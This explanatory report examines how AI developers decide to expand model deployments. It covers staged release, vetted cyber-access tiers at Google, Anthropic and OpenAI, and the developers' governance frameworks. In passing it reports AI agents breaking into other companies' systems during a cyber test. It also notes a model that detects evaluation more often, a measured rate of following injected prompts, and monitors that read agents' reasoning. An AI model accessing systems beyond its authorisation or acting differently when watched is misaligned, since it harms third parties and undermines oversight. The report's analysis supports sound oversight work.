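# Criteria and decision authority for expanding a frontier model's deployment

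## What it means to expand a deployment

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, often release a new model in steps. A small group of vetted users gets it first, and larger groups follow days or months later. Someone has to approve each step before it happens. Outsiders usually learn of the decision from a product announcement, which may include little about how the company made it.

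Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026 is a recent case. Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September as "rolling out soon". According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, the first outside users were mostly cyber defenders from Fairwind, a Google programme that vets organisations and admits only approved teams. On 13 October Google opened Argon to paying customers, but not to people on the free plan. Digital Trends reported that developers and businesses could use it through the paid tier of the API (the interface through which other software calls the model), and that Pro and Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and in Google Search.

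Google explained in September why it was waiting to expand access to Gemini 4 Argon. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, it wanted to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or an email that hijack the model), its monitoring of the model's conduct, and the sealed "sandboxes" in which it tests the model. Feedback from the first users would help. Google also said, in a passage in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access. It meant to release the model to everyone else "as soon as possible".

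*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published with the October release, presented Google's approach to safety and security. Google also released the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian account of the launch, reported that Google had improved the protections against misuse in time for the wider release.

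It is still hard to find a rule for when to expand in any of this. The September passages quoted in the press list what Google wanted to improve and which groups would get access next. They don't give a score the safeguards had to reach, a minimum testing period, or a person or committee with the final say. Google also gave no date beyond "soon", as Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that the wider release would come only after Google had finished testing with government agencies and trusted partners, but the outlet's October article doesn't report the results of that testing.

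Google probably did have internal rules. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a section on governance. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes the model card (a short public summary of a model and its tests) as saying that the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, had "satisfied required launch thresholds". So Google had pass marks for at least some tests, though the phrase alone does not reveal what they were, and thezvi did not find it reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card's last update to 13 October, the day of the release, so outsiders could not read the updated card before then.

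### Stages, and the ways to widen them

A deployment stage is a period in which a defined group may use a model with defined capabilities and safeguards. An expansion is a move to a stage with more users, capabilities or autonomy, or with fewer safeguards. The stage decision is the choice to expand, hold, narrow or withdraw the deployment. A rollback narrows the deployment by returning the model to an earlier stage.

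The most visible way to expand a deployment is to admit more users. Both the number of users and what the developer knows about them matter. Fairwind has more than 650 partner organisations, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, and Google has vetted them. It knows little about a new subscriber beyond their ability to pay. Under the September plan, paid API customers and subscribers to Ultra, the most expensive tier, would get access first, with a wider rollout afterwards. In October, subscribers to the cheaper Pro tier got access on the same day as that first group, which combined two of the planned steps.

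A developer can also give the same users more capable technology. That may be a stronger version of the model or a function the developer has so far withheld, such as fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data). Some capabilities can be expanded gradually, such as the maximum length of a response. Google's Argon can produce up to a million tokens (word fragments) in one response, up from Google's previous limit of 64,000. Google made that change between models, but a developer could also raise such a limit in steps after release. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, calls for a new round of review when an update adds video to a text-only model, even though the product keeps its name.

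Removing safeguards also expands a deployment. Kavukcuoglu said that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon "without cyber guardrails", because people who defend networks need to find and test the same flaws that attackers exploit. The smallest group therefore had the fewest restrictions. On 13 October, Google opened Argon to paying customers with the guardrails on. Punto Informatico reported that Google also widened access to Fairwind that day. If the new members got the same terms as earlier members, Google also offered the unguarded version to more organisations, though this second expansion received little news coverage.

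Tools and autonomy can grow while the model and its users stay the same. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that the Gemini app gained task management and connections to more than 40 other apps along with Argon. If a model that drafts emails is also allowed to open the mailbox and send them, it can do damage before anybody reads its output. Customers with API access can write their own scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, call tools and work through long tasks, so a developer that withholds its own scaffolding slows this kind of expansion without preventing it.

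The last way to expand a deployment is to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and attach any tools they like. Partnership on AI warns that developers will then be effectively unable to shut down what others build. Publishing the weights therefore expands the deployment in every other respect at once and leaves the developer almost no further stages to decide on for that model. Google kept Argon's weights private, and the access routes that Digital Trends listed all run through Google's own services.

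The question "has Google released Argon?" therefore has no single answer. On 13 October, many more people gained access to the model and it gained more tools, but the weights stayed with Google and the public still could not use the version without safeguards. The web page for Google's second announcement, also called *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), was titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". That title was wrong about the users, since free accounts were still waiting, and it left out everything else. A description of an expansion needs to cover who may use the model, what it can do for them, what safeguards restrict it and which systems it can access.

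### Two kinds of harm, and who has to prove what

The harms at issue are misuse and unauthorised action. Misuse is when a person uses the model to cause harm, such as by writing an attack on a hospital's network or getting help with a biological weapon. In unauthorised action, the model causes harm nobody asked for by taking a step its user or developer did not permit. Researchers usually call the underlying problem misalignment. This had already happened by September 2026, according to Digital Trends, which reported that agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. Google's report assesses the two kinds of harm separately, under "misuse" and "loss of control".

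Different ways of expanding a deployment affect misuse and unauthorised action differently. Misuse depends heavily on who the users are and what the model will refuse them, so vetting users helps a lot. Unauthorised action depends more on the model's tools, its autonomy and the length of its tasks. Vetting reduces this risk much less, because an honest security engineer can start an agent that then accesses systems it should not. According to Punto Informatico, Google addressed unauthorised action by training the model to respect system boundaries and stop to ask for human confirmation, and by using a monitor that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning to block violations early.

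Prompt injection falls between the two, because the attacker is neither the user nor the model. It also shows why numbers matter when a safeguard works well. In Google's tests Argon followed injected instructions in 0.7% of cases. If that rate held outside the laboratory, ten thousand attempts would produce about seventy successes and a million attempts about seven thousand. The safeguard would be exactly as good at both scales, and the harm a hundred times larger. (Real attackers adapt to defences, so the true rate could well be worse than the test rate.)

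Developers manage these risks through safety frameworks, published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards and decisions it requires. These frameworks define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. In the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose severe risks without further protection. Broadly, the developer tests the model, compares the results with the thresholds, adds safeguards where a threshold is near and then decides whether the model with its safeguards is fit to release.

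In the report's summary, which thezvi quotes, Google wrote that it could not rule out that Argon, before any mitigations, was approaching the first critical levels for help with high-impact cyberattacks and for biological weapons information. It also could not rule out a further level, which it tracks for signs that a model could undermine or evade human oversight. Google added safeguards in response and concluded that the model was safe to use.

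"Cannot rule out" is a statement about the burden of proof. On capability, Google required extra safeguards for Argon if its evaluators could not show that the model was harmless, even if they had not shown that it was dangerous. The burden of proof matters again when someone has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough, because unclear evidence could count for or against them. One chapter of the report tests the safeguards, including their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to talk a model out of its restrictions). Such tests yield a failure rate, but someone still has to decide how much failure is tolerable for this group of users. A company can be cautious about capability thresholds and quite relaxed about that later decision, and an outside reader of "cannot rule out" would notice only the caution.

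### From publishing weights to widening access

The term "staged release" goes back to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading news and spam in bulk, so it held back the full model and published the weights of a small version, with 124 million parameters, in February. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. OpenAI used the time between releases to look for problems and inform the next release.

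This was nearly the reverse of the procedure for Argon. Anyone could download GPT-2 at every stage, so access was as wide in February as in November, while the model's capability grew. OpenAI could not reverse any stage. If it had found serious misuse in June, it could have withheld the larger versions, but not recalled the copies already on people's computers.

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API, at first only to people it admitted from a waiting list. Other leading developers adopted much the same approach, though some still publish weights. With hosted access, a company can add users without changing the model, and it can monitor use, tighten safeguards quickly or cut off an account. "Staged release", which for GPT-2 meant releasing a weaker version before a stronger one, means little more for hosted models than starting with limited access and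 fixing problems as they appear. Partnership on AI reflects this newer sense when it tells developers with a phased rollout to choose the guidance for their current stage and return to it as their plans progress.

A developer that hosts its model can reverse a bad expansion more easily than one that publishes the weights, at least for future use. It can also expand more casually, since adding a subscription tier may only require a change of settings. A slow rollout is worth more the further the new model exceeds what people can already use and the less the developer can trust its own tests. A small improvement with reliable tests hardly needs one. Argon looks like a harder case because Google reported a significant step up in dangerous capabilities over earlier Gemini models, and thezvi found in the report that Argon recognises much more often when it is under evaluation. This makes its good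 behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Four questions about any expansion

The developer, a government or an independent body may decide whether to expand a deployment. They differ in what they know about the model, what they stand to gain or lose from its release, and what they can enforce. The government process for Argon was voluntary, so Google made the final decision.

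A narrow stage of deployment should inform the decision to expand, but it does so only if it resembles the next stage in the relevant way. The defenders who used Argon in September without cyber guardrails could report on its skill at finding software flaws, but very little on how well the guardrails would hold against a hostile customer in October. That evidence had to come from Google's own tests and its other testers.

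An advancement criterion is a condition that must hold before an expansion. A developer can set a numerical criterion in advance, or gather the evidence first and then make an overall judgement. thezvi thinks all the large developers are moving towards overall judgements, an approach he thinks works where the safety culture is strong and fails where management only wants to appear safe. He considers their practical decisions so far reasonable, but also thinks that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

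If nobody decides whether to expand a deployment, the outcome depends on the default. Under a default-hold rule, the deployment stays as it is until someone approves the expansion, while under a default-expansion rule, it goes ahead unless someone objects. Google did not announce either kind of rule for Argon, but it had set no public date, so inaction would have left the model with its September users. Anyone who wanted to launch therefore had to make the case for it. If Google had promised Ultra subscribers the model by 13 October, an engineer with doubts on the 12th would have had to argue for a delay.

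## Verified users and trusted-access tiers as intermediate stages

Many staged releases include a trusted-access stage, in which the developer opens a model, or capabilities it withholds from the public, to outside users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Google's Fairwind programme, whose members got Argon first, is one example. OpenAI and Anthropic run similar programmes, and all three are for cybersecurity.

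OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It then added tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they defend networks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider set of security offerings. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to provide Claude Mythos, its most capable family of models for cyber work, to organisations that maintain critical software. It also ran a smaller scheme that relaxed the safeguards on its other models for vetted security teams. On 6 October, Anthropic announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that a single three-tier programme would replace both.

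### From application to revocation

*Cyber Verification Program*, an Anthropic help page, gives the fullest public account of how such a tier works. For example, a small penetration-testing firm, whose clients pay it to break into their systems and report how it got in, might want Red Team Access, the middle tier.

An administrator of the firm's account applies through an online portal and proves their identity with a government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie. The firm supplies its legal name, address and registration number and describes what it will use Claude for. An established testing firm then needs one further proof, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted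 report or client reference from the past twelve months. It must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its own devices and uses a login method that resists phishing. Anthropic may still reject a firm that meets all of these requirements.

Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. If the firm qualifies for the lower tier, Defense Access, it gets that access while it waits. Approval for Red Team Access lets up to 75 people use the models to develop exploits and simulate attacks with far fewer automatic blocks. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and damage to physical systems stay forbidden in every tier, and the safeguards against biological misuse do not change.

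By default, Anthropic retains the firm's data to look for misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep the exemption for internal work.

The firm still can't use any of this for its clients, because approval covers only work on its own code and systems. Serving customers requires a second application for each service. If that succeeds, the firm's staff may run the model and hand over finished, reviewed work, but customers may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would allow either. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. If the firm exceeds its 75 seats, all its workspaces automatically lose access until it is back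 within the limit.

Google's Fairwind program works similarly, though Google has published less detail about it. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may use the cyber model for authorised attack simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis. They may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how those employees use the model, and may not share or resell it.

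OpenAI checks individuals and companies separately. Individuals go through a government ID check and the kind of customer check that banks perform, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, and those without one return to ordinary access. Companies fill in a form about their identity, relationship with OpenAI and intended use, and accept extra legal terms. OpenAI is less strict than Google about passing capabilities on. Approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build them into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

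OpenAI's security access programme has had two tiers since August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches, while Daybreak Red also allows offensive work. Red members also get GPT-5.6-Cyber. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that OpenAI built this model to refuse fewer of the riskier dual-use requests.

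Anthropic measured how much each of its tiers unlocks by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each tier's safeguards. The results below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and, for the top tier, from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

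| Access | Who can apply | Seats | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | No application | n/a | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | 75 | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | 25 | No safeguards in the test | 67.6% |

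The biggest increase in access is from the Defense tier to the Red Team tier. Red Team members complete 68% of trials, about the same as with no safeguards. Some blocks remain in that tier, such as on deploying ransomware, but this benchmark did not trigger them. For the operations the benchmark covers, Anthropic relies on vetting, monitoring and contract terms to prevent misuse by Red Team members, because the model will carry out those operations.

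### How the programmes grow

Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in more than 15 countries and in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported a new total of about 200 and noted that Anthropic declined to name the new partners.

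In October the admission rule changed from selection by importance to application by anyone who qualifies. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used. Other security teams, and even individual researchers on an ordinary paid plan, could apply for Defense Access, with a target response time of two days. One company that joined the programme is signageOS, which makes software for managing digital signs and supports more than 180,000 connected devices, according to invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026). It is very unlikely that signageOS would have been listed among the world's 200 most consequential targets.

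Google launched Fairwind on 2 September with its 650 partners already in place. It gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and the technology platforms that many others build on.

The developers have published much less about when they will widen access further. In June Anthropic made general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities depend on "highly robust safeguards" against misuse, which it said neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. This condition is clearer than OpenAI's or Google's because it identifies something that must exist first, but Anthropic doesn't say how robust the safeguards must be. OpenAI promises in *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* to keep expanding "as we learn, with safeguards that rise with capability". Google says it will expand partner access while working with industry and governments to find "the right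 balance between open access and robust security". An outsider could not use either company's statement to tell whether an expansion had come too early.

Anthropic published the benchmark results along with the October expansion and said they gave it confidence that it could share these capabilities more widely. That is better than no evidence, but readers cannot tell from results released with the decision what result would have stopped the expansion.

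### Admitting one more member, and opening the doors

"Expanding access" can mean admitting one more member to a tier or opening the tier's capabilities to everyone, and these decisions need different evidence. To admit a member, the developer checks whether the applicant is a real testing firm, has authority to test these systems, and can keep its accounts secure. The developer can largely establish this from documents, and a mistake affects one account, which it can close. To open the capabilities to everyone, the developer needs evidence of how the model and its safeguards will hold up with people it knows nothing about, and even a long record of correct admissions doesn't provide that.

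Anthropic doesn't admit every user itself, so it may never have checked the person using the model. Once it has approved an organisation, that organisation's administrator adds people without a new application, although in the upper tiers they must belong to the team named in the original application. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user automatically.

A developer can also release a model to the public while keeping the trusted-access tier's capabilities restricted, as Google did with Argon. Opus 5.5 is also generally available, but its public version blocked every trial on the benchmark.

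Relaxing the admission rule is a less visible decision that falls between the other two. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that admitted that many by making applications easier could end up with something close to a general release without having decided on one. It would still differ from a general release because every member has shown identification, and Defense Access keeps blocks that stopped 46 of 50 attack trials. Red Team Access removes most of the blocks, so relaxing its admission rule would be a much larger step, and a developer should arguably treat it as a separate stage decision.

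### What a clean record among vetted users is worth

Six months without a serious incident in a trusted-access tier is weak evidence that a developer can safely widen access, because the developer picked the tier's users for being unlikely to cause incidents.

Some invented numbers show how weak. Suppose one member of the public in 10,000 would try to use the model for an attack, and vetting keeps out 99% of such people. Inside the tier, about one user in a million is then an attacker. A tier of 10,000 users would contain 0.01 attackers on average, so there is roughly a 99% chance that it contains none. The developer would see a clean record whether its safeguards were excellent or worthless. If it then opened the model to ten million people, about a thousand attackers would arrive. Better vetting makes the problem worse, since it leaves even fewer attackers to test the safeguards. (How much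 a given number of clean months can prove is a statistical question, which the section on monitoring evidence takes up.)

The safeguards also differ between the stages, as they did for Argon. Red Team members met no blocks on Anthropic's benchmark, so their ordinary work does not test the public version's blocks. Where an organisation is exempt from data retention, the developer has less to examine and may detect no misuse only because the logs are missing.

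Other evidence from vetted users transfers better to a wider release. They can establish how capable the model is, because a dishonest researcher could use it to find the same flaws an honest one does. They also notice when safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, and Anthropic warns members of its own programme to expect some wrongful blocks. Evidence about unauthorised action by the model transfers only partly. A vetted tier can reveal such action because it doesn't require a malicious user, but security teams give the model different tasks and tools from those the public will. Stolen accounts are also informative, since the thief hasn't been vetted. Developers' demands for hardware keys and short-lived credentials suggest that they take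 the risk of account theft seriously.

A developer is better off testing its public safeguards directly. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and to the UK's AI Security Institute so that they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. A developer could also ask members of a red-team tier to attack the public version, which would provide evidence about the next stage. Among ordinary users, those with the lightest vetting are the best guide to how the public will use the model. Individuals who got Defense Access with an ID check and a description of their work resemble the public far more than engineers who test a power grid do.

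### Time to patch, and how much of it defenders have used

A trusted-access tier could make the later public release safer even if the developer learned nothing from it, because defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. Google calls this head start an "adaptation window". OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes the same case more urgently. This is a good argument for a tier, and one can check it by counting the flaws that defenders have fixed.

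Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 in its own scans of open-source software by October. Reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of these critical or high in severity. The partners' figures come from 33 survey reports. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The consultancy Booz Allen said that one analyst with Mythos reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. These numbers are self-reported, and Anthropic has not published what share of the flaws has been fixed, as the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) pointed out.

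The public ledger of findings in open-source software looks bad. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 37,966 findings in early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought the count to a wider audience.

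The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) accepts part of this criticism and rejects part. The ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects, so it omits those that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. That omission matters a great deal, since most of the verified flaws were in partners' own systems. The denominator is also doubtful. Anthropic had counted only 5,500 verified flaws from its open-source scans by October, so most of the 37,966 were presumably still unconfirmed. Dividing 217 by 5,500 gives about 4% instead of 0.6%. That is still low after seven months, though maintainers may have fixed some flaws that the ledger did not yet record as fixed.

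In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It had said in June that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws. Extending the restricted stage therefore helps less than it seems to, unless someone also pays people to do the patching.

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many rivals to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic will publish serious flaws that it reports from January 2027 after 30 days instead of 90, because it thinks another model may well find the same flaw. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, plans to reach a 30-day deadline in 2028.

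If the tier is meant to give defenders time to patch serious flaws, the natural criterion for expanding access would be the share they have patched. Anthropic's stated condition for general release is about safeguards instead. Good safeguards could easily be ready while most of the flaws are still unpatched, or rivals might release similar models before either condition is met.

### Who is left outside

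Restricted access tends to favour organisations that are already well defended. A large bank has a security team, certificates and a contact at the developer. A rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library may have none of these, and attackers know it. Glasswing selected participants by scale of harm, which made sense because access was scarce but almost inevitably put small organisations last. Fairwind applicants need a Google Cloud account team, and Anthropic's programme excludes users on the company's free plan.

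Another complaint is that access is uneven across countries. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June came from a little over 15 countries. NATO alone has 32 members, so many close US allies probably had no partner in that group. Anthropic did not name the organisations, which makes the gaps hard to check. A more awkward problem is that Anthropic reviews each applicant to the top tier together with the US government. A European company that tests its own country's power grid may therefore need a foreign government's involvement to get the strongest tools. In December Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud to American public-sector teams for US government work, provided they pass its checks and meet extra conditions.

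The developers' best answer is that patches also reach people without access to the model. When a partner fixes a flaw in software that 100 million people depend on, a hospital in an excluded country gets the fix with its next update. This works for shared software, but it doesn't protect code that a ministry or a local utility wrote for itself.

They have also eased eligibility rules and offered alternatives to restricted access. Individuals can now get Defense Access, and a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access without formal accreditation. Anthropic is sending engineers to infrastructure operators, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Google lets any Cloud customer run CodeMender, its code-repair tool, with publicly available models. Its charity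 has put $36 million into 35 clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and utilities. Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand its geographic reach "much further", but gave no date.

Some of this help creates work for the people it is meant to relieve. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans, and no person reviews the results before the projects receive them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received 34 reports that have since become public. By VulnCheck's count, they decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

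## When the developer decides

Google decided for itself when paying customers could use Argon, and Anthropic decides which security firms qualify for Red Team Access. Most large developers have published outlines of how they make such decisions, but these cover a model's first release much better than any later expansion.

### From test results to a signature

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, is unusually specific about who does what. Early in development, Meta's staff record what they expect a new model to do and how the company plans to deploy it, and they choose comparable models to measure it against. They usually test a version without safety measures. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign one of three risk levels. "High" means that releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such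 as a cyberattack with mass casualties. Meta may release such a model only after showing that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". At the "critical" level, Meta also restricts further development.

Staff then assess the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The research or product teams review that assessment, joined by specialists from other disciplines "as needed". The Chief AI Officer or the Director approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. Meta's board has general oversight, and the company publishes a "preparedness report" around the time of the release.

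The Director is a weak check on the Chief AI Officer because the Director works under them. One passage of Meta's framework lets either officer approve a release, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Employees who think Meta has broken the framework can report this anonymously, but their reports go to both officers as well as to Meta's internal governance team, so the people who made a disputed decision will read the complaint about it.

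Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework set out broadly similar procedures. The entries below describe their 2025 versions. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Google has since issued version 3.1, and OpenAI began a rewrite in August.

| Developer | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who oversees or is told | What calls for a new assessment later |
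|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Staff write reports on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the company goes ahead | A notably more capable model |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Staff write reports on capabilities and safeguards; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety committee of the board | A significant change in deployment conditions, such as fine-tuning, major new features or published weights |
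| Google (September 2025) | Staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body | Government authorities, if a serious risk remains unmitigated | A later version with meaningful new capabilities |
| Meta (version 2) | Staff and reviewers, under the Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer or the Director | Board; public report | New tools, scaffolding or media that materially raise dangerous capabilities; a move from closed to open release |

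OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of OpenAI employees, and the chief executive can reject its advice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes the group's role more loosely. Under it, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee, so it is unclear whether every release still goes to the group.

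The last column of the table matters most for expansion. All four companies promise to reassess a model when it becomes notably more capable. OpenAI and Meta also cover some changes that leave the model itself the same, such as changes to its tools or the publication of its weights. None of the four clearly requires a new review when the same model, with the same safeguards, goes from a thousand users to ten million. OpenAI's phrase about deployment conditions could cover that growth, but the examples OpenAI gives are all technical changes.

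Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to give trusted users a version of a model with fewer safeguards only after it had set criteria for doing so and shown that other controls would give equivalent assurance. These conditions govern entry to a tier like Red Team Access, but they don't settle how large the tier may grow.

Meta comes closest to having a rule for expanding a release from a small group to a large one. It calls a release to a limited percentage of a product's users a "controlled deployment". Before such a release, Meta makes a preliminary assessment if the new model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than anything it has deployed before. The preparedness report for the full release must then include the findings from the controlled deployment. Meta also promises to update the report "promptly" when it moves a model from closed to open release.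 This commits Meta to publishing the update, but it is less clear whether the move also needs a new approval. Meta does assess risk for each proposed setting.

In November OpenAI described three stages: research, deployment to its own employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. A release to twelve outside testers and a release to every subscriber both count as external deployment, so the published procedure does not require another review to expand from the first to the second.

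### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 strained these procedures more than any earlier launch. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of those agents, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it made its training systems more secure.

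On 7 August OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Astra reaching "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cybersecurity. OpenAI slowed the release, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

The controls applied inside the company first. OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. It also added what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which can stop employees from using a model at all. The monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI held back a large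 training run for future versions of Astra until the new requirements were in place, and restarted it on 28 August.

The Critical designation followed on 1 September. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

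A developer that chooses when to designate a model also chooses when the obligations attached to that designation begin. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. It designated Astra as Critical only when it was also ready to declare the safeguards sufficient, so the requirement to halt never visibly applied. OpenAI had already acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. But it delayed only "parts of Astra's development" and continued smaller-scale work, which is milder than a halt.

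On 1 September OpenAI also stated that the safeguards were adequate for release while it was still performing a new wave of red teaming. It gave reporters no release date that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later it released the model and reported that it had carried out new rounds of red teaming. As with Anthropic's benchmark results in October, a reader cannot tell what finding would have changed the release date.

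OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. In its launch announcement, it promised access "over the coming days" to subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and to developers through the API. A gap of days gives a company time to find a faulty classifier or many wrongly blocked requests, but very little time to discover misuse that an attacker is trying to hide.

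OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of alpha testers at first, with the vetted defenders of Daybreak Blue to follow. The company did not say what condition had to be met before the second group got access. On 5 November it announced a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber. Astra's public version refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so the company can restrict one user's access while expanding everyone else's.

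OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and acknowledged to reporters that the limits would stop some defenders from fixing weaknesses.

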